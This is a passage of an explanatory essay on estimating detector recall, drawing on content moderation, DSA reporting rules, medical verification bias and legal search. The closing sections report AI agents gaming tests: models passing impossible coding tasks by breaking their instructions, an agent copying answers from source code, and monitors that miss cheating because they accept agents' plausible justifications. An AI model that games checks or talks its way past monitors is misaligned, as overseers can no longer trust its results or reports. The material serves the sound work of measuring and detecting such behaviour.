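Meta has changed what counts as "proactive" at least twice since then. Under the old method, a post counted as proactive if Meta's systems detected it first, even if a user reported it before Meta acted. Since the last quarter of 2022, a post has counted only if Meta found and acted on it before any user reported it. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts. It removes 900 before any report, detects another 60 first but removes them only after users report them, and learns of the remaining 40 from users. The proactive rate is 96% under the old method and 90% under the new one. Meta found that the change made only a minor difference to its actual figures.

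The second change, in the third quarter of 2023, raised the rate for several types of violation. Until then, when a user reported a post, Meta also counted the comments beneath it as user-reported. Now it counts a comment as user-reported only if someone reports the comment itself. A similar rule applies to Facebook Pages. If a user reports a Page and Meta finds a violating post on it that nobody reported individually, the post counts as proactive even though the user's report led Meta there. These conventions are defensible, but they mean that a rate from 2021 and one from 2026 measure slightly different things.

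Meta still uses rates of this kind, such as the 92% for scam ads. The more significant addition is precision, the share of removals that were correct, which Meta first published worldwide in December 2025. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In the same report, mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all content produced. Both figures describe the same errors, but the error rate looks much smaller in the second because the denominator includes hundreds of billions of posts that Meta took no action on. By mid-2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

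Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement.

The hate-speech series is harder to follow because Meta relaxed its policy. In the first quarter of 2025, after the change, Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, about a fifth of the number for the last quarter of 2021. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) calls this the lowest figure since 2018. Some posts that would once have been missed violations are now allowed. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the current section on what Meta calls hateful conduct covers prevalence, content actioned,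 the proactive rate, appeals and restored content, but not recall.

### What user reports and appeals can prove

A platform's records may still be able to refute a claim about recall, because known misses set an upper limit on it. Agarwal and colleagues, whose theoretical paper tests no platform's data, count as a *confirmed miss* any item that the platform left up and later removed because of a user's report, judging it by the same rules and on the same evidence. With *T* correct removals and *C* confirmed misses, the limit is

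$$\text{recall} \leq \frac{T}{T + C}$$

For their platform with 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses, this caps recall at 87.7%. If the platform also reversed 47,000 of those removals on appeal, *T* is at most 953,000 and the cap falls to 87.2%.

The platform may have been right to leave up some of the posts counted as confirmed misses. With a million correct removals, a platform can have 95% recall only if it missed no more than about 52,600 violations. More than 62% of the 140,000 confirmed misses would therefore have to be wrong before the platform could have 95% recall.

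Appeals allow a similar check on precision. Suppose the platform has announced in advance that at least 97% of its removals will be correct, which gives it an *error budget* of 3%. By reversing 47,000 of its 1,000,000 removals, it has conceded that 4.7% were wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because some people with good grounds for appeal never appeal, but it can't be lower unless some of the reversals were mistaken. For the platform to have met its target, at least 36.2% of the reversals would have to be mistaken. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge whether that many mistakes are plausible.

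The platform knows it has exceeded its budget as soon as it grants the 30,001st appeal, even if others are still undecided. That happens after about 64% of the eventual 47,000 reversals. If the eventual total were 150,000, it would happen after 20%.

The usual objection to complaint data, that people who complain are not typical, is a good one when the data is used for an *estimate*. The paper cites European Commission figures for the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), when users contested about 165 million moderation decisions and platforms overturned about 30% of them. This doesn't mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are mistaken, because people are more likely to contest decisions they believe are wrong.

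A bound can be valid even if the users who complain aren't typical. Each justified reversal is one wrongful removal, no matter who requested it or how many other users stayed silent. Suppose a platform rightly removes a million posts and misses a million more, so its recall is 50%. If it confirms 14% of the misses through user reports, the upper bound on its recall is 87.7%. If it confirms 5%, the bound is 95.2%, and at 1% it is 99%. The bound is less informative when users report fewer misses, but even if they reported every miss, it would not fall below the true 50%.

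Davy gives an example of what an outsider can learn from appeals data. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the additional removals were wrongful. Appeals data can't establish precision, however, because willingness to appeal varies among people and groups.

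### When the bounds fail

The bounds fail unless every reversal counted belongs to one of the removals in the denominator. Suppose a platform makes two million removals in one quarter and one million in the next, and eventually reverses 3% of each. If half of the first quarter's 60,000 reversals happen in the second quarter, along with all 30,000 reversals of the second quarter's own removals, the second quarter's log shows 60,000 reversals against one million removals. The apparent error rate is then 6%, twice the real one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore require the platform to follow each group of removals over time rather than count what happened in a calendar quarter.

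The reasons for restoring content also matter. In the last quarter of 2021, Meta acted on 5.5 million pieces of violent and graphic content on Instagram and restored 2.5 million. This suggests that at least 45% of the removals were wrong, but the restored count also includes items that nobody appealed. On Facebook that quarter, users appealed about 200 actions against suicide and self-injury content, while Meta restored about 95,300 pieces, so nearly all of them must have been restored for reasons other than those appeals. A reversal also proves nothing about the original decision if the user supplied new evidence, the rule had changed in the meantime, or the platform restores posts on appeal whenever it is in doubt. The paper advises suspecting mismatched counts first when an alarm goes off.

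The cap on recall also fails if *T* leaves out violations that the platform removed by another route, because the cap is then too low. The paper describes this as the weakest point of the method, since platforms typically remove content by several routes.

Wrong removals can also go undetected because the people who decide appeals work from the same rulebook as the software and may have had the same training. If they all misread a rule in the same way, the platform rejects valid appeals, and the number of reversals stays low however many removals are wrong.

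Comparing appeals with an internal audit does not solve this, though it looks like the obvious next step. Suppose an audit sample puts precision between 98.5% and 99.5%. Out of a million removals, at most 15,000 should then be wrong, so 20,000 reversals would seem to show that moderation is poor. In fact they would show that the audit's range was wrong or that the reversals were miscounted. If precision really falls to 90%, and a new audit correctly puts it between 89% and 91%, the permitted number of wrongful removals rises to 110,000 and the alarm stays silent. The comparison tests the audit and cannot detect a decline in moderation that the audit has measured correctly. (The authors also reject capture-recapture, which would estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between audits and appeals.)

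If the check finds no contradiction, the platform may have met its target, or too few people may have complained. Sometimes the check could not have found a contradiction at all. If a platform allows appeals against only 2% of its removals, for example, reversals cannot exceed a 3% error budget even if it grants every appeal. Agarwal and colleagues want such results reported as "uninformative", by a criterion fixed before anyone looks at the data. It is unknown whether the bounds would often show that a real platform had missed its target, and they concede that the precision check would be of little use if reversal rates were far below error budgets everywhere.

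### What EU law requires

These checks need published figures, and the DSA obliges platforms to publish some. Article 15 requires a platform that uses automated moderation to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its tools. The article does not define accuracy, and overall accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for the million sessions. Wei and colleagues showed this by testing a crude keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but removing nothing would have been about 94% accurate. The filter found only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was harmless.

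The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets templates for the reports, with separate entries for accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms must fill in separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and the largest must also break the results down by language. The templates apply to the largest platforms' data from July 2025 onwards, and the first full reporting year for other platforms is 2026.

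Platforms must describe their indicators of accuracy, "namely the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this wording limits the calculation to posts that the software removed. The software flagged every post in that group, so there are no false negatives, and recall would always be *TP*/*TP*, or 100%. There are no true negatives either, so accuracy would be *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*), which is the formula for precision.

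Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. Human moderators remove another 300 violating posts that the classifier missed, and 4,800 violating posts stay up.

| What "recall" covers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the classifier removed | 900/900 | 100% |
| Violating posts removed by any route | 900/1,200 | 75% |
| All violating posts | 900/6,000 | 15% |

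The 75% has the same weakness as the proactive rate, which is that it leaves out violations that stay up, so only the 15% is recall in the ordinary sense.

There is a good case that the Commission meant the ordinary sense. "For automatically removed content" can be read as naming automatic removal as the decision under evaluation, not as limiting which posts to examine. The regulation's list of possible indicators includes the miss rate, the specificity and the *false omission rate* (the share of unflagged posts that are violations), none of which is informative unless the platform also examines posts that its software left up. But the text doesn't settle the matter, so a platform could report 100% and cite the literal wording. Before the templates were final, Wei and colleagues warned that companies might choose whichever metric and test data suited them best.

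The regulation requires a platform to describe how it calculated each indicator, so a reader can at least find out which version it chose. Agarwal and colleagues welcome this rule, but it permits the definition they criticise most, which is accuracy as the share of decisions that no complaint overturned. A platform that overturned 47,000 of 1,000,000 decisions could report 95.3%, but the 47,000 reversals can't test that figure because it was calculated from them. If the platform had refused 20,000 of the complaints behind those reversals, it would have reported 97.3%. Complaints could contradict an accuracy figure based on a fresh review of randomly chosen removals.

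The law also does not require platforms to set a target in advance, so complaint records cannot be used to show that a platform missed one. Agarwal and colleagues propose that each platform declare an error budget for a defined category of content and set it independently of complaints. They expect that companies would choose targets low enough to be sure of meeting, and suggest requiring them to publish the target they use internally.

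In a different field, where platforms describe the moderation they undertake on their own initiative, the regulation requires something closer to a count of missed violations. Platforms must give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its percentage of all views. Where applicable, they must also estimate how many views such content receives before they act on it. To calculate the percentage, a platform has to examine content that its systems let through as well as content it removed.

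## Sampling the cases the detector passed

The most direct way to find out how many violations a detector missed is to examine cases it did not flag. Reading all of them is usually impossible, so reviewers draw a random sample, an oracle decides which of the sampled cases are violations, and an analyst scales the result up. (Meta's prevalence figures come from a similar sample, drawn from all views of content.) If the detector passed *N* cases, and the oracle finds *x* violations in a random sample of *n* of them, the estimated number of misses and the estimated recall are

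$$\hat{M} = N \times \frac{x}{n} \qquad \widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{TP}{TP + \hat{M}}$$

The company with a million sessions has 400 confirmed catches and 999,500 unflagged sessions. Suppose its reviewers read a random 3,000 of the unflagged sessions and find one violation. At that rate, the detector missed an estimated 333 violations, for a recall of 400/733, or 55%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single violation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 misses to about 1,860, so recall could be between 18% and 98%.

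The reviewers have already read every flagged session, so sampling from the unflagged ones is more useful than sampling from all million. They could also sample from all million and check how many of the violations they find had a flag, using the sample as a second list, as in capture-recapture.

### When the sample is clean

If the 3,000 sessions contain no violations, the formula gives zero misses and 100% recall, which would be a rash conclusion. A better question is how many misses there could be without the sample showing any. If a share *p* of the unflagged sessions are violations, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

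$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a sample of *n* cases would be clean less than 5% of the time, so 3/*n* is an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication can say only that its risk is probably below 3%.

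If the company finds no violations in a sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions, then fewer than 0.1% of all its unflagged sessions are violations. The monitor could still have missed up to about 1,000, so its recall is at least 400/1,400, or 29%. The company could guarantee only 0.04% from the monitor's records alone, and raising that to 29% took reading just 0.3% of the unflagged sessions. If the monitor had missed 3,600 violations, the sample would have contained about 11 of them and would almost never have been clean, so the company can rule out a recall of 10%. If the monitor had missed 400, the sample would have contained 1.2 on average and would have been clean 30% of the time, so the company can't tell whether its monitor catches half of all violations or nearly all of them.

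To show that recall is at least *R*, the company needs a clean sample of about

$$n \approx \frac{3N}{TP} \times \frac{R}{1-R}$$

| Recall the company wants to show | Misses this allows | Clean sample it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 7,500 |
| 75% | 133 | 22,500 |
| 90% | 44 | 67,000 |
| 95% | 21 | 142,000 |

The rule slightly overstates the larger sample sizes because it doesn't account for reviewers never reading the same session twice. At five minutes each, reading 67,000 sessions takes about 5,600 hours.

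Even if the monitor is good, a sample of that size may include violations it missed. Suppose true recall is 95%, so the monitor missed 21 violations. A random sample of 67,000 would include at least one of them about 77% of the time. If it included exactly one, the company would have to enlarge the sample to about 107,000 and find no more violations to show 90% recall.

The required sample depends on the ratio of unflagged sessions to catches, not on the amount of traffic. A company with ten million sessions and 4,000 catches also needs to sample about 67,000 sessions, so larger systems can review a smaller share of their traffic. Rarer violations require a much larger sample. A company with only 40 catches in a million sessions could miss just four violations at 90% recall, and reviewers would have to read nearly half of the unflagged sessions.

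These calculations hold only if every unflagged session that the claim covers had an equal chance of selection. If reviewers take all 3,000 sessions from one Tuesday, the limit applies only to that Tuesday. A sample drawn from the monitor's log can't include traffic that never reached the monitor, such as the encrypted connections at Equifax.

### Reading more of the likelier cases

Many detectors score each case and flag those above a threshold. Cases just below the threshold are more likely to be misses than cases with very low scores, so reviewers can find more misses per hour by reading more of the cases near the threshold. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to searching AI agent transcripts with automated scanners, recommends stratified sampling for this purpose, with groups that include cases near the threshold and cases in which the scanner had low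 confidence. For scanners that report only what they detect, the guide also advises reviewing transcripts in which they detected nothing.

An analyst must then correct for the uneven sampling. The usual method, *inverse-probability weighting*, weights each sampled case by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 20,000 of the company's unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold and the other 979,500 scored lower. Reviewers read a random 1,000 from each group and find ten violations near the threshold and none in the lower-scoring group. Each near-threshold session had a one-in-20 chance of selection, so the ten violations count as 200, and estimated recall is 400/(400 + 200), or 67%.

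Each low-scoring session in the sample represents about 980 sessions. If the reviewers had found one violation among the sampled low-scoring sessions, the estimate would have been about 1,180 misses and a recall of 25%. By the rule of three, the low-scoring group could contain about 2,900 misses even though reviewers found none in the sample. Stratified sampling gives a good estimate of the near misses, but reviewers still have to read many low-scoring sessions to rule out violations there.

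Weighting also corrects the company's earlier recall figure of 400/401, which came from pooling all the flagged sessions with a sample of one in 400 of the others. The single miss in that sample now counts as 400 misses, so recall is 400/800, the correct 50%.

### A test of AI scanners

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used stratified sampling and weighting to measure the recall of AI scanners. The scanners read transcripts of agents attempting a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for testing AI models, and look for four kinds of flaw in it. These are access to the answer, answers that are easy to guess, unclear instructions about answer format, and tools that fail. In one transcript from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, the agent had access to the answer. It was supposed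 to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting plot, but it copied the labels from the source code. Human graders scored each transcript from 0 to 3 for each flaw, and a score of 2 or more counted as a violation.

The researchers expected violations to be rare, so a simple random sample would have contained few of them. They aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted each graded transcript by the size of its group divided by the number graded in that group. They ran two versions of each scanner, one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The "raw" column below gives the unweighted share of confirmed violations in the graded sample that the scanner flagged.

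| Flaw | Scanner model | Flagged / confirmed violations | Raw recall | Weighted recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 52/62 | 84% | 70% (58–84%) |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 32/62 | 52% | 42% (33–53%) |
| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 14/20 | 70% | 25% (13–51%) |
| Unclear answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 12/20 | 60% | 45% (27–70%) |
| Guessable answers | GPT-5.4 | 18/19 | 95% | 93% (80–100%) |
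| Guessable answers | Sonnet 4.6 | 9/19 | 47% | 44% (29–64%) |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 9/10 | 90% | 74% (42–100%) |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 2/10 | 20% | 17% (0–46%) |

Raw recall is too high in every row, because the graders read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the others. For unclear answer formats, weighting even changes which scanner looks better. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed violations, but the six it missed came from groups in which the graders had read far fewer of the transcripts. For the weighted figure to be 25%, each missed violation must have counted, on average, about seven times as much as each caught one. (The intervals for the two scanners overlap heavily, so the new ranking is itself uncertain.)

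The intervals are wide because the graders found few violations. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed violations, enough to measure recall to within about ten percentage points for a scanner that catches half of them. They found that number difficult to reach even with the stratified design, and the table shows between 10 and 62 for each flaw. They calculate that if 10% of transcripts contained a violation, collecting 100 by random sampling would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts. In the million sessions, which contain 800 violations, it would mean reading about 125,000.

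The graders in this test could see the scanners' output, which may have improved their grading, since some of the flaws were difficult or impossible for them to identify without help. But they had this help only for flagged transcripts, where the output included an explanation of the flag and pointed to the relevant messages. If graders therefore missed more violations in the transcripts that neither scanner had flagged, the measured recall is too high.

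An earlier set of transcripts, which the researchers used to develop the scanners, offers a partial check because its graders couldn't see scanner output. Between that set and the later test, where graders could see the output, recall for access to the answer rose from 53% to 70% for the GPT-5.4 scanner but fell from 47% to 42% for the Sonnet 4.6 scanner. We would expect a rise if graders were deferring to the scanners, but only one scanner showed it. The two sets also came from partly different benchmarks, so the comparison doesn't establish whether graders deferred.

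Mohl and colleagues also adapt the rule of three to graders who overlook some violations, by dividing the limit of 3/*n* by the grader's recall. To show that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts contain a flaw, a grader who never misses one needs a clean sample of about 60, a grader who recognises 80% of them needs about 75, and a scanner that recognises half needs about 120. If the company's reviewers would recognise only 80% of the violations in the sessions they sample, their clean sample of 3,000 allows for about 1,250 misses instead of 1,000, and the guaranteed recall drops from 29% to 24%. This adjustment assumes that someone checks every apparent violation and excludes false alarms.

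### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors can rarely biopsy a random sample of people whose test results were normal, because biopsies are invasive and expensive. Medical researchers therefore often have to work with whatever biopsies were done. In 1983 the statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for the resulting verification bias. Their method is to estimate how common the disease is among the verified patients with each test result, and apply that rate to all patients with the same result.

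*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* works through a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. After correction, recall falls to 57% (67/117) and specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

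In a simple case like this one, the correction gives the same answer as inverse-probability weighting, which counts each biopsied patient with an abnormal scan as 100/75 patients and each one with a normal scan as ten. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, compared several corrections on simulated patients. With a true recall of 90%, a disease affecting one person in ten and only 200 patients, both methods underestimated recall by about six percentage points on average. With 1,000 patients, the bias was very small.

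The result also depends heavily on a few biopsies. If the 40 patients with normal scans had included two cancers instead of five, corrected recall would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. The same paper found this problem in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancers. Of the study's 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected recall of 100% because it found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced this to 70%.

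Larger studies can have the same weakness if few patients with normal results are verified. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) applies the correction to 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 had the invasive test that confirms the diagnosis, including 44 of the 1,265 with normal scans. Five of those 44 had the disease. Each of the five represents about 29 patients, so the correction lowers recall from 97.5% to 81.9%, with an interval of 68% to 93%.

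#### Who gets a biopsy

The correction works only if, among patients with normal scans, those who had biopsies resemble those who did not. Random selection would ensure this, but doctors select patients for reasons such as other symptoms. In the example of 500 people, suppose doctors were three times as likely to biopsy a patient with a normal scan if that patient had cancer. The five cancers they found would then represent about 18 instead of 50, and recall would be 79% instead of 57%.

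If the reasons were recorded, an analyst can take them into account. For the heart scans, grouping patients by whether they were at least 60 changes the corrected recall from 81.9% to 84.0%. If the reasons were not recorded, the analyst can only try different assumptions about how strongly doctors favoured sick patients, and report the range of results.

Another option is to assume nothing about the unverified patients and calculate the extremes, as Chang and Zhang did for unread cases. *Diagnostic Performance of 99mTc-MAG3 Renal Scintigraphy for Acute Tubular Necrosis*, a study of kidney transplants, reports both these extremes and the Begg–Greenes correction. Doctors scanned 42 transplants and biopsied 25 of them, and the scan detected 14 of the 15 cases of tissue damage that the biopsies found. The correction raises recall slightly, from 93.3% to 94.9%, because transplants whose scans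 showed no damage were more likely to be biopsied. If the scan was wrong about every transplant without a biopsy, recall was 77.8%; if it was right about all of them, recall was 96.6%. This range is usefully narrow because only three transplants with scans that showed no damage were not biopsied.

Because verification is expensive, researchers must also decide how to divide it between positive and negative results. Irwig, Glasziou and colleagues derive the best division from Begg and Greenes' formulas in *Efficient study designs to assess the accuracy of screening tests*, and point out that the savings come from verifying fewer of the many negatives. The example company has so few flags that it can read them all and spend the rest of its budget on unflagged sessions. A company with far more flags than people can read, such as Anthropic, would have to sample both groups.

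#### The prostate cancer test

In 2003 Punglia and colleagues applied such a correction to the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Of 6,691 men in a screening study, 705 had a biopsy because their PSA was above 2.6 ng/ml or a physical examination was suspicious. The researchers used these biopsies to model how the chance of cancer varied with age, race, family history and other factors, then estimated how many cancers biopsies would have found in the remaining men (Karr 2003, *Lowdown on PSA levels*). They concluded that the usual threshold of about 4 ng/ml might miss 82% of cancers in men under 60 and 65% in older men, which would make its recall as low as 18% and 35%, respectively.

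The researchers acknowledged that unrecorded factors might have influenced both who had a biopsy and who had cancer. Their result for men under 60, an *area under the curve* of 0.86, also depended on small numbers. This score summarises a test's performance across all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. No biopsy had found cancer in a man under 60 whose PSA was below 0.9 ng/ml. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a single cancer in that group would have lowered the score to about 0.78.

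A clinical trial soon provided more direct evidence. *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level* (Coltman, Crawford and colleagues, 2004) reports on 2,950 men whose PSA had never exceeded 4 ng/ml and whose physical examinations had always been normal, but who had a biopsy after seven years in the trial. Doctors found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%). The rate fell steadily from 26.9% among men with a PSA between 3.1 and 4.0, just below the threshold, to 6.6% among those at 0.5 or less. Stratified sampling relies on this kind of gradient, but researchers who had biopsied only men near the threshold would have missed the cancers in the lowest group.

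These results didn't establish that doctors should lower the threshold. About 85% of the 449 cancers were below the trial's cutoff for high grade, and some of them might never have caused harm. In an editorial on the 2003 study, Schröder and Kranse warned that a lower threshold would lead to more overdiagnosis and potentially more overtreatment. Low overall recall matters less if most of the missed cancers are harmless, so a study also needs to measure recall for the cancers that doctors most need to find.

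### A lawsuit with 40,000 documents

Lawyers face the same problem when they search an archive for evidence, because they see only the documents the search returns. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search system on nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, from a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case ran the searches, and the lawyers read the results and asked for further searches until they were satisfied. The lawyers required at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each request was complete only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search had reached that level.

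Blair and Maron then measured precision and recall for 40 of the requests. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches found only about 20% of the relevant documents. For one request, every retrieved document was relevant, but recall was 2.8%.

To find the missed documents, the researchers had the lawyers read samples of the documents their searches had not retrieved. Unlike the graders in the scanner study, the lawyers didn't know that these samples came from outside their search results, so they had no reason to dismiss a document because the search had not retrieved it. The researchers used the other 11 requests to check their sampling and to look for bias in the lawyers' judgements.

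Blair and Maron drew their samples from only part of the archive. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of all the unretrieved ones would have had to be very large. They instead chose groups of unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant material, and sampled at random within those groups. They could then estimate the number of misses in each group but not in the rest of the archive. Any relevant documents missed elsewhere would have lowered recall further, so the 20% is an estimate of the maximum recall.

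If a random sample of everything the detector passed contains no misses, it puts a minimum on recall, whereas Blair and Maron's method puts a maximum on recall. Their maximum was low enough to refute the lawyers' belief that they had found 75% of the relevant documents. A maximum of 90% would not have confirmed that belief, because the researchers might have looked in the wrong places.

The lawyers may have mistaken precision for recall, since most of what they read was relevant. Blair and Maron tested this by looking at the requests for which the lawyers had accepted the first set of results. Precision for these was 85.4%, somewhat above the average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also asked a lawyer to repeat five of the searches in person, in case the paralegals were the problem. The lawyer's average recall was 15.2%, compared with the paralegals' 10.7% on the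 same requests, but this difference was not significant either. Blair and Maron blamed the search method, which required users to predict the exact words in relevant documents. A user who guessed wrongly never saw the documents that would have revealed the mistake.

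## Testing with violations whose answers are already known

With random sampling, reviewers may have to read thousands of innocent cases to find one violation the mechanism missed. A tester who creates the violations already knows where they are.

The tester creates or collects cases that can be labeled without the detector, for example by writing agent sessions that break the rule on purpose. The tester hides the labels from the detector and its developers, so they serve as a *held-out oracle*. The detector then processes the cases with the settings it uses on ordinary traffic, and the tester counts how many violations it flags. The denominator is the number of known violations in the test, which the detector can't change. The test also needs cases that don't break the rule, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every violation.

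Suppose the company with a million sessions plants 50 violations in its traffic and the monitor flags 45 of them. Recall on planted cases is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. (The company has to leave the planted sessions out of its other statistics, or its 400 confirmed violations will become 445.) If real violations are as detectable as planted ones, the 400 confirmed violations are about 90% of the real total:

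$$\text{real violations} \approx \text{real violations caught} \times \frac{\text{planted}}{\text{planted and caught}} = 400 \times \frac{50}{45} \approx 444$$

If the monitor catches real violations at the same rate as planted ones, it missed about 44, and the interval for recall implies a total between about 418 and 509. The records would be exactly the same if the monitor caught 90% of planted violations but only half of real ones, and the true total would then be 800.

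### From software bugs to airport X-rays

The formula comes from software testing. In 1972 Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed *fault seeding*, in which one person plants bugs in a program and others test it without knowing where the bugs are. If the testers find 16 of 20 planted bugs and 40 real ones, the program probably had about 50 real bugs, and about ten of them remain.

The same reasoning applies if the testers find no real bugs. Suppose they find all 19 planted bugs and nothing else. If the program contained one real bug that was as hard to find as the others, the chance that it would be the last of the 20 to turn up is one in 20. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the program contains no real bug of that difficulty. The calculation doesn't cover design errors that appear only under heavy use, which may be much harder to find than planted typing mistakes.

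Airports use planted cases to test their X-ray screeners. *Threat image projection* software inserts a picture of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener has responded, the software reveals that the item was artificial and records a hit or a miss. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would otherwise have almost no data on how often its screeners miss one. The pictures appear without warning during ordinary shifts, so the hit rate reflects fatigue and time pressure, which a classroom test would not capture. The test doesn't measure whether a colleague searching the bag by hand would have found the weapon. If the library of pictures is small, screeners can also learn to recognise them.

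### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

People can still disagree about whether a planted case breaks the rule. Some researchers avoid this problem for AI agents by setting tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts tasks from two existing programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real open-source projects). Each task has a written specification and a set of automatic tests. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the specification, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a second test with a different expected result. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the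 tests. A correct solution therefore fails the altered tests, so any agent that passes has broken its instructions.

The idea comes from *mutation testing*, in which engineers make small changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. The researchers had an AI model change the tests instead. They then checked the SWE-bench tasks by running the original correct repair and an empty one against the altered tests, which both should fail. One of them passed in 8.8% of the tasks with one changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, so the researchers removed these tasks. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those had no standard solutions.

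GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer. These rates include only successful cheating, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed counts as honest. They also depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting the model stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. A rate from impossible tasks therefore can't be applied to everyday work, where an agent usually has an honest way to succeed.

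Every transcript of a passing attempt contains a violation, so the transcripts can also be used to test monitors. Zhong and colleagues gave AI monitors 193 such transcripts from the LiveCodeBench tasks and 2,371 from the SWE-bench tasks. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the simpler LiveCodeBench problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50%, and one based on the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In some of the misses, the monitor had accepted a plausible reason the agent gave for its change.

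The false-alarm rate was harder to measure. The researchers also ran the monitors on transcripts of agents that had passed the original, unaltered tasks. They read some of the flagged transcripts, and most of those contained real cheating. Passing an unaltered task doesn't prove that an agent didn't cheat, so the share of these transcripts that a monitor flags is only an upper limit on its false-alarm rate.

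#### Hidden tests and natural shortcuts

Hidden tests are another way to catch cheating on programming tasks. The evaluator shows the agent some of the tests and withholds the rest, so a program that merely returns the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces an environment in which cheating is easy and compares hidden tests, AI judges and a check for edited test files with human review. The AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

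Hidden tests show exactly whether a program gives the right outputs, but they are only an approximate check for whether the agent cheated. An agent that doesn't cheat can fail them because its program has a bug, and an agent that edits the test file will pass if it also writes a correct program. Tasks that can be passed only by cheating avoid the second problem because no correct program passes them.

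Researchers have since tried to make the opportunities to cheat more realistic. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby metadata. (*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.) Some tasks stand alone, and others form chains that imitate longer projects. These shortcuts are closer to those an agent encounters in real work. However, success no longer proves that the agent cheated, so the evaluator needs other evidence that it took the shortcut.

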